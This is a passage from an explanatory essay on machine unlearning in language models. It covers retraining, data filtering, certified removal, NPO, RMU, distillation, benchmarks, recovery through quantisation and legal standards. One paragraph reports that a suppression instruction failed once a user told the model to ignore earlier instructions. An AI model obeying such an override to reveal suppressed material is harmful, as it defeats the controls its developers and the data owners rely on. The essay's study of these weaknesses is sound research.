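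The best scores come from an optional last step that adjusts all the router entries together, using public texts chosen to resemble each owner's data. Deleting one entry afterwards may leave a slight trace of that owner in the others. Strict removal would mean either repeating this step or skipping it, and skipping it lowers the average score from 52.4 to 51.3.

Owners may also worry that their experts could reveal training data while in use. The researchers gave several models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 mathematics documents and generated ten continuations of each document with each model. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The mathematics expert alone reproduced 1.6% of the documents, and FlexOlmo with that expert included reproduced 0.7%. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend differential privacy, a training method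 that limits how much any single item can affect the weights.

*MetaMoE* (2026) criticises the router entries because each starts as the average of numerical summaries of an owner's private texts. It proposes mixing in public texts to hide that average. *FlexMoRE* (2026) objects that full-size experts need too much memory, and replaces some of them with much smaller ones. *EMO* (2026) uses no data labels. It makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts, and specialisms emerge during training. This avoids much of the sorting, but one owner's documents could end up in several pools, so it seems less suitable for removing data by owner.

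### Leaving a subject out from the start

If a developer knows before training which data it must exclude, it can filter that data out, as the Apertus team did with sites that had opted out. This gives the same result as exact removal without training the model twice. Some filtering is now routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing duplicates and sensitive personal data before training.

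In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to try to produce a language model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but was otherwise normal. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, keeping the relevant documents for some models and removing them for others.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The strict version removed everything flagged. In a milder version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored almost half of them. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, under 1% of the computing needed to train a model. At Olmo's price, that is less than $6,000.

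The filtered models did about as well as guessing when assessing each possible answer separately, and their general abilities showed no clear decline. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject with 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models that had learned the subject and then had that knowledge suppressed.

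Later work suggests this resistance is not guaranteed. *DETER* (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion weights, and found that the models could relearn the subject from very little material. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that complete filtering makes a model independent of the removed documents but does not determine how fast it can relearn their content. However, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, though it does not establish whether this continues beyond 7 billion weights.

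Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered ones. Filtering seems to work less well against habits such as abusive language. The researchers suspect this is because habits don't depend on precise facts from a small set of documents.

### What the remaining data still teach

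*Deep Ignorance* filtered out nearly a tenth of the documents because it aimed to remove material on a subject. A contributor's objection usually covers only their own pages, and the facts on those pages often appear elsewhere. If another walker's text mentions a stile described in a contributor's guidebook, a model retrained without the guidebook may still be able to describe the stile. The retraining would still be exact, because a model that had never been trained on the guidebook could describe it too.

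A retrained model may reproduce some of the removed text even if the removal worked. In the FlexOlmo test, the public model reproduced 0.1% of the mathematics documents, although it had not trained on that dataset. The openings of those documents seem to have left only one likely continuation. A fair test would therefore compare the retrained model with one that never trained on the data, rather than require zero matches.

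### Copies and descendants of the old model

Retraining produces a new model but leaves the old one unchanged. If a company runs its model only on its own servers, it can switch to the new version and delete the old weights. If it has published the weights, it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded, which is the same problem the maintainers of a withdrawn dataset face. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once the public can download it.

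Many people who downloaded the model will have fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further for their own purposes. Suppose a hotel chain fine-tuned the footpath model on guests' questions. Its version started from the old weights, so the guidebook pages still influence it. The chain would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the group's new model, which it could do easily, but only if it kept the questions.

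A model can also influence other models through the text it writes. *It's All Training* (2026) describes four language models trained on an entirely artificial collection of text. The collection's makers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to produce examples, trained smaller models on those examples, and used the smaller models to generate the collection. They also released the collection for others to use.

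Even if Google removed a book from Gemini by retraining it perfectly, none of those four models would change. Exact removal from them would mean producing new examples with the retrained Gemini, training the smaller models again, generating a new collection and training the four models on that. After so many steps, the influence of one book is probably tiny, but exact unlearning requires that there be none. Nobody is likely to do all this for one author, but it might be worth considering if a large part of Gemini's training data turned out to be unlawful.

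A developer can bring back the removed data's influence if it uses its old model to write or grade training material for the new one. The final Beam model, for instance, learned partly from two teacher models. If Beam's developers had to remove data that had shaped a teacher, they would have to retrain that teacher before retraining the final model, so they would need a record of which models had helped train which.

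## Adjusting a trained model so that it forgets

A developer that can't afford to retrain can use approximate unlearning, which changes the trained model's weights a little further so that the model behaves roughly as if it had never seen the removed data. For the footpath group, the 30 guidebook pages would be the forget set, the data whose influence it wants to remove. The other 970 pages would be the retain set, the data whose influence should stay.

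Adjusting a trained model to forget data usually takes far less computing than retraining it. It is much harder to tell how well the adjustment has worked, because a claim that the model has "roughly" forgotten the data can rest on anything from a mathematical limit to a good score on a few questions.

### A guarantee for simple models

Certified removal, the strictest form, limits how far the result can differ from retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, made the same comparison as in exact unlearning, between adjusting a trained model to remove an item and training without the item from the start. Suppose someone inspects the finished weights with a test that answers yes or no. The removal is (ε, δ)-certified if every possible test meets two conditions:

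P(yes for the adjusted model) ≤ e^ε × P(yes for the retrained model) + δ

P(yes for the retrained model) ≤ e^ε × P(yes for the adjusted model) + δ

No test can be much more likely to give a positive result for one kind of model than for the other. ε limits how much more likely that result can be, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, the removal is exact.

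In two of their experiments, Guo and colleagues set ε to 1 and δ to 0.0001. Since e^ε is then about 2.7, a test that flags 10% of retrained models could flag up to about 27% of adjusted ones. If the test flags a model, someone who had thought retraining and adjustment equally likely could be at most about 73% sure that the item had once been in the data.

An adjusted model can still reveal that it was trained on the removed data, even if its weights are close to those of a model trained without that data. Suppose only the guidebook mentions the Fox Inn, and the model has one weight for each name. A model trained without the guidebook gives the inn a weight of exactly zero. An adjusted model with a weight of 0.001 makes almost the same predictions, but anyone who sees that weight can tell that the guidebook was in the data.

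For simple models, Guo and colleagues calculate the adjustment in one step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Training aims to find the weights with the lowest loss, a measure of the model's total error. At those weights, the items' contributions to the slope of the loss cancel out. Δ is the removed item's contribution, and H describes how the loss on the remaining data curves. Δ and H together determine how far the weights have to move for the remaining contributions to cancel again. Statisticians call H⁻¹Δ the item's influence function.

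Suppose three walks take 2, 4 and 9 hours, and the model predicts the same number for every walk. If the loss is half the squared error, added up over the walks, the best prediction is the average, 5. To remove the nine-hour walk, the group calculates the slope of that walk's loss at 5, which is 5 − 9 = −4. Each remaining walk adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 2. The new prediction is 5 + (−4)/2 = 3, the average of 2 and 4.

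The answer is exact because squared error forms a parabola. In logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, the curve is not quite a parabola, so a single step misses the lowest point by a little. The direction of the miss can reveal information about the removed item. Guo and colleagues hide this information by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. Each removal uses up some of this protection, and when it runs out, the developer has to retrain.

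In a test on a million photographs of different kinds of scene, the method lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% but let the model handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. However, only the last layer was trained on those photographs. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had already converted each photograph into a list of numbers, and the guarantee holds only if none of the Instagram pictures has to be removed.

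### Why the guarantee stops at large networks

The one-step update relies on a loss with a single lowest point. A large neural network's loss has many low points, and without the removed item, training might have ended at a different one. Guo and colleagues say that their method does not support such losses.

H is also too big to calculate, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 49 billion billion entries. A developer could estimate an item's influence with less computation, but *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that such estimates, while fairly accurate in small networks, were often wrong in very deep and wide ones. The random term also has to be present from the start of training, which rules out any model trained without it.

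Even some simple models need more than one step. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that when the data has very many dimensions, hiding the error of a single step requires so much noise that the noise damages the rest of the model, even if the developer removes only one item. A second step considerably reduces the noise needed.

### Four ways to adjust a language model

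The usual methods for language models have no such guarantee. The oldest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights so that the model predicts the forget set worse rather than better.

There is no limit to how badly a model can predict a text, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that gradient ascent keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has forgotten the text. The weights move further from their starting values, and the model soon writes gibberish about everything. Many developers therefore combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, a method known as gradient difference, which slows the damage.

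Negative preference optimisation (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, eases off as the model forgets. It adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

(2/β) × average of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

- x is a prompt, such as a question or the opening of a passage, and y is the answer or continuation in the forget set. The average covers all such pairs.
- θ stands for the weights under adjustment, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the adjusted model continues x with y.
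- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the original model did so.
- β is a positive number that sets how soon the pressure eases.

At first the two probabilities are equal, and NPO gives a passage's gradient the same weight as gradient ascent does. With β set to 1, that weight falls to 18% of its initial value once the passage's probability is a tenth of what it was, and to 2% once it is a hundredth. With a smaller β the weight falls more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

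A third group of methods changes the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In representation misdirection (RMU), the developer trains chosen layers so that the forget set produces activations pointing in a random direction, while the retain set produces much the same activations as before. The later layers then receive no useful information about the forgotten subject.

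The fourth approach, distillation, trains a fresh model to imitate the adjusted one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why this might be necessary. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages almost perfectly matched those of the English-only model. When they taught both models Korean, the adjusted one learned it much faster, because its weights still held knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its predictions.

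A model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same predictions had no such head start. Lee and colleagues therefore suppress an ability with one of the other methods, then distil the result into a model with random weights. Because full distillation takes about as much compute as training, they also tried mixing random noise into the suppressed model's weights and repairing the damage by imitation. Adding more noise makes the forgetting more durable, but the repair then takes more compute.

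At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing. Training the largest Olmo 3 model would cost an estimated $2.75 million, so the method would still cost about $1.7 million to $2.2 million. It looks more attractive to a developer that was going to distil its model anyway, or that can't find all the disputed text. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

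The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained it too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original training used. The new model also learns from a teacher model trained on the disputed text, so it does not meet the definition of exact unlearning, however durable the forgetting is.

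### What the tests measure

The simplest test gives a model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the original. The usual score, ROUGE, measures overlap in wording, so a model that paraphrases the passage can pass. A second test therefore asks questions about the content. *BLADE* (2026) uses another AI model to judge whether an answer reveals what the first model was meant to forget.

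Membership inference means guessing whether an item was in the training data. A model usually predicts text it trained on better than similar text it has never seen. After a successful removal, it should predict the forget set about as well as unseen text. A clumsy adjustment can make it predict the forget set far worse, which also reveals that those items were in the training data. If a model was trained on patient records about one disease, unusually good or unusually poor predictions of a patient's record could reveal that patient's diagnosis.

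Researchers also have to check what the model can still do, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question would pass the first two tests.

The target is the score of a model retrained without the removed text, which isn't zero because even that model can guess some of the text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that this retraining isn't feasible for modern large models and that researchers use substitutes, with no common standard. In most studies, researchers fine-tune an existing model on new material and then try to remove part of it. They can repeat the fine-tuning without that part, using little compute, to see what the right result looks like.

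### TOFU and MUSE

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests forgetting with 200 invented authors, so that facts about them could not have been in a model's earlier training data. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. A model is trained on all 4,000 and then adjusted to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Further questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general measure how much this damages the model's other knowledge.

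Maini and colleagues' benchmark measures forgetting by dividing the average probability a model gives to five wrong answers by the probability it gives to a reworded version of the right one. A statistical test checks whether these ratios look like those of a retrained model. None of the four methods they tried was effective.

Later methods soon did better. NPO was the first to give reasonable results when a model had to forget half the authors or more. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes a method that scored 0.99 out of 1 for forgetting two authors. The paper also found that earlier methods produced mostly nonsense answers when the model had to forget 10 or 20 authors.

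Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They tested eight methods on models with 7 billion weights. These are some of the results for news:

| Model | Wording recalled | Questions on the forget set | Membership score | Questions on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
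| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO kept close to the original on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

A membership score near zero matches the retrained model. A large negative score means the model still shows signs of having been trained on the articles, and a large positive one means it predicts their text worse than the retrained model does.

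The model adjusted with gradient ascent has the best membership score of the adjusted models, but it can no longer answer any questions. The model adjusted with NPO and training on the retain set almost stopped reciting the articles but still answered many questions about them. That might satisfy a newspaper that only wants to protect its wording, but it would not help a person who wants the model to forget what an article reported about them.

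The methods also did more damage to the models' other abilities as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and when four requests arrived one after another. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends that every comparison state the size and order of the requests and whether they overlapped.

In both benchmarks, the model learns the disputed material in a short fine-tuning at the end of training. A walker's page would normally appear somewhere in the middle of trillions of tokens, followed by weeks of further training. A method that can remove recently learned material may not be able to remove material learned that much earlier.

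### The best recent scores

The fairest comparison of methods on TOFU comes from Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, who gave each one the same 27 attempts to find good settings. Higher is better in every column:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Retained ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
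| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

A model adjusted with SimNPO forgets about as much as a retrained model and keeps all of its other abilities. Its privacy score is lower because membership tests can still distinguish it from the retrained model. Gradient difference makes a model forget far too much, which makes the data it was meant to forget stand out.

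The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one very low figure pulls it down. The retrained model gets only 0.58, because the score counts its correct guesses about the missing authors as failures to forget. In principle, a method could score higher than retraining by forgetting more than it should. Dorna and colleagues also warn that other ways of combining the figures produce very different rankings.

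They also tested the measures themselves by training 30 models with the forget set and 30 without it, then checking how well each measure distinguished the two groups. The most reliable measure overall was extraction strength, which is based on how much of a passage a model needs before it can complete the rest. Two of the four membership tests separated the groups slightly better, but their results on adjusted models often changed after quantisation, even though quantisation adds no information to a model.

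Research in 2026 has moved to larger models and looks inside them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), for example, applies 12 methods to models with 3 to 32 billion weights and examines both each model's output and where inside the model the adjustment has had an effect.

### Forgotten material that comes back

Quantisation means storing each of a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and companies routinely do it to run models more cheaply. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six unlearning methods to the MUSE benchmark and then quantised the resulting models. With the methods that try to protect a model's other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits per weight.

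The cause is rounding. Quantisation divides the range of the weights into equal steps and moves each weight to the nearest one. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. At 4 bits the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1, and at 8 bits it is 0.8/128, or about 0.006. If unlearning has changed one weight from 0.32 to 0.34, the result is:

| Precision | Original model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.32 | 0.34 |
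| 8 bits | 0.319 | 0.338 |
| 4 bits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Quantising the adjusted model to 4 bits removes the adjustment. *QUAIL* (2026) shows more generally that if most weights change by less than half a quantisation step, the quantised versions of the original and adjusted models will behave alike, and the adjusted one will retain what the original had learned. Developers keep the changes small to avoid damaging the model. For unlearning, they often set the learning rate, which controls the size of each change, at least ten times lower than for ordinary training.

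Larger changes survive rounding but do more harm. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes only to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This helped, but the outcome depended heavily on the exact settings.

Two methods from 2026 withstand quantisation better. With *KUDA* (2026), most of the forgetting survived at both 8 and 4 bits, though the 4-bit models lost some general ability. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that on MUSE's news articles, 4-bit quantisation raised the wording score from 1.1 to 5.8 and the question score from 19.4 to 28.8. Some knowledge may have come back, but both scores remained below those of MUSE's retrained model. On the Harry Potter books, both scores fell. Careful developers now seem able to test for problems caused by quantisation and largely avoid them.

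Further training is harder to guard against. In their distillation study, Lee and colleagues retrained adjusted models on the forgotten material, and those adjusted by methods that need less computation recovered it rapidly. Dorna and colleagues ran a similar test on a pool of about 400 adjusted models, leaving out those that had forgotten too little or lost more than a fifth of their general ability. The rest gained roughly twice as much from the text, measured by overlap in wording, as a model that had been retrained without it. This fits the *Deep Ignorance* results, where filtering a subject out before training lasted much better than suppressing it afterwards.

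Quick relearning is less alarming for a copyright owner than it sounds, because anyone who retrains the footpath model on the guidebook already has a copy. It mainly shows that information was still in the weights. It becomes a practical problem when training on unrelated data brings the material back, which researchers have also observed. For example, a hotel chain that fine-tuned the model on its guests' questions might bring back material from the guidebook without having seen it.

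### Removing data, removing knowledge and suppressing outputs

Even a method that passed all these tests might not do what a law or contributor requires. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, argue that people use "unlearning" for aims that need different methods. The guidebook's publisher could ask the footpath group for any of these:

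| The publisher's demand | What would meet it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Don't train on our pages | Retraining without them | Blocking the model's answers |
| Don't let the model know our routes | Removing every source that describes or implies them | Retraining without the guidebook alone |
| Don't show our text to users | Stopping the model from producing it | Deleting the training files but keeping the model |

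Someone can remove an item from a dataset before training if they can find it, but a model builds up knowledge from many items, often without any one of them stating it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed Disney pictures of him. The data did include people's own photographs, some of them from Disney World.

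Trying to remove everything that might contribute to a model's knowledge of a subject soon becomes absurd. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer could delete comic books, pictures of spiders and anything red or blue. Privacy requests raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If a woman asks a company to remove her pictures, the company has to decide whether that includes family photographs and those where she is in the background.

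A model can reveal something about a person whose data it never had. If it has learned from thousands of similar people who agreed to the use of their records, it may correctly infer a woman's illness when a user types in her age, address and job. Retraining a model without a person's records would therefore not prevent this kind of inference.

Suppressing outputs covers adjustments that make certain answers less likely and filters that check answers before the user sees them. Bogen and colleagues put most "unlearning" methods for generative models in this category. The information may still be in the weights, so these methods would probably not satisfy a law that requires the removal of training data. The developer may even have to keep the disputed material so that a filter can detect it.

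Filters miss some infringing outputs and block some lawful ones. Copyright law forbids outputs that are "substantially similar" to a protected work, and no program can reliably apply that standard. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing image of Mickey Mouse would also block parodies and other cartoon mice.

Instructions to the model are weaker still. *DUET* (2026) asked a model 500 questions about Harry Potter, with and without an opening instruction designed to suppress the answers. The instruction reduced its score from 40 to 4.5, but the score rose back to 37.6 when the user told the model to ignore earlier instructions. A model trained to behave as if it always had the instruction scored 6.0 before the same request and 7.3 after it.

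### When an adjustment or a filter may be enough

Some duties don't require developers to remove anything from a model's weights. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 "right to be forgotten" ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. By analogy, a filter that stops a chatbot from repeating a person's old conviction might satisfy a similar request. Bogen and colleagues suggest that regulators judge whether a developer made reasonable efforts, and not impose huge fines if a model still occasionally produces something close to the removed data.

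Guo and colleagues set the strictest standard but accept that weaker forms of removal may meet the data owner's expectations. Maini and colleagues are optimistic about private individuals because someone who appears in only a few documents should be easier to forget, with less damage to the model, than a president or a pop star.

These arguments are strongest when the complaint is about what users see. Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's pictures after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The arguments are weaker if a court treats memorised text in the weights as a copy, as the Munich court did with song lyrics, because a filter would leave that copy in place. An adjustment might remove it, but OpenAI would need better evidence of that than a low score on one test.

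The European Data Protection Board's standard is more permissive towards approximate methods. It depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to extract personal data from a model, and the tests described above measure something close to that. A developer that plans to release a quantised version would have to run the tests on that version too.

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can put a filter in front of the model, prevent outsiders from retraining it and correct mistakes as they come up. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, and the forgetting has to withstand any change people make to the model. So far, only retraining from scratch without the removed data and compute-intensive forms of distillation have come close to achieving this.

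Developers can also use filters and adjustments until a retrained model is ready. MUSE gives the EU's deadline for a deletion request as 30 days, while the largest Olmo 3 model took 56 days to train. A developer could immediately filter out the details of the person who made the request, and leave the data out of its next model. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes training a single model both to forget specific knowledge and to refuse questions about it.

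Adjusting a model so that it forgets does not help a walker who objects to the training itself. The model would stop repeating the walker's descriptions, but the group would keep using whatever else it had gained from them.
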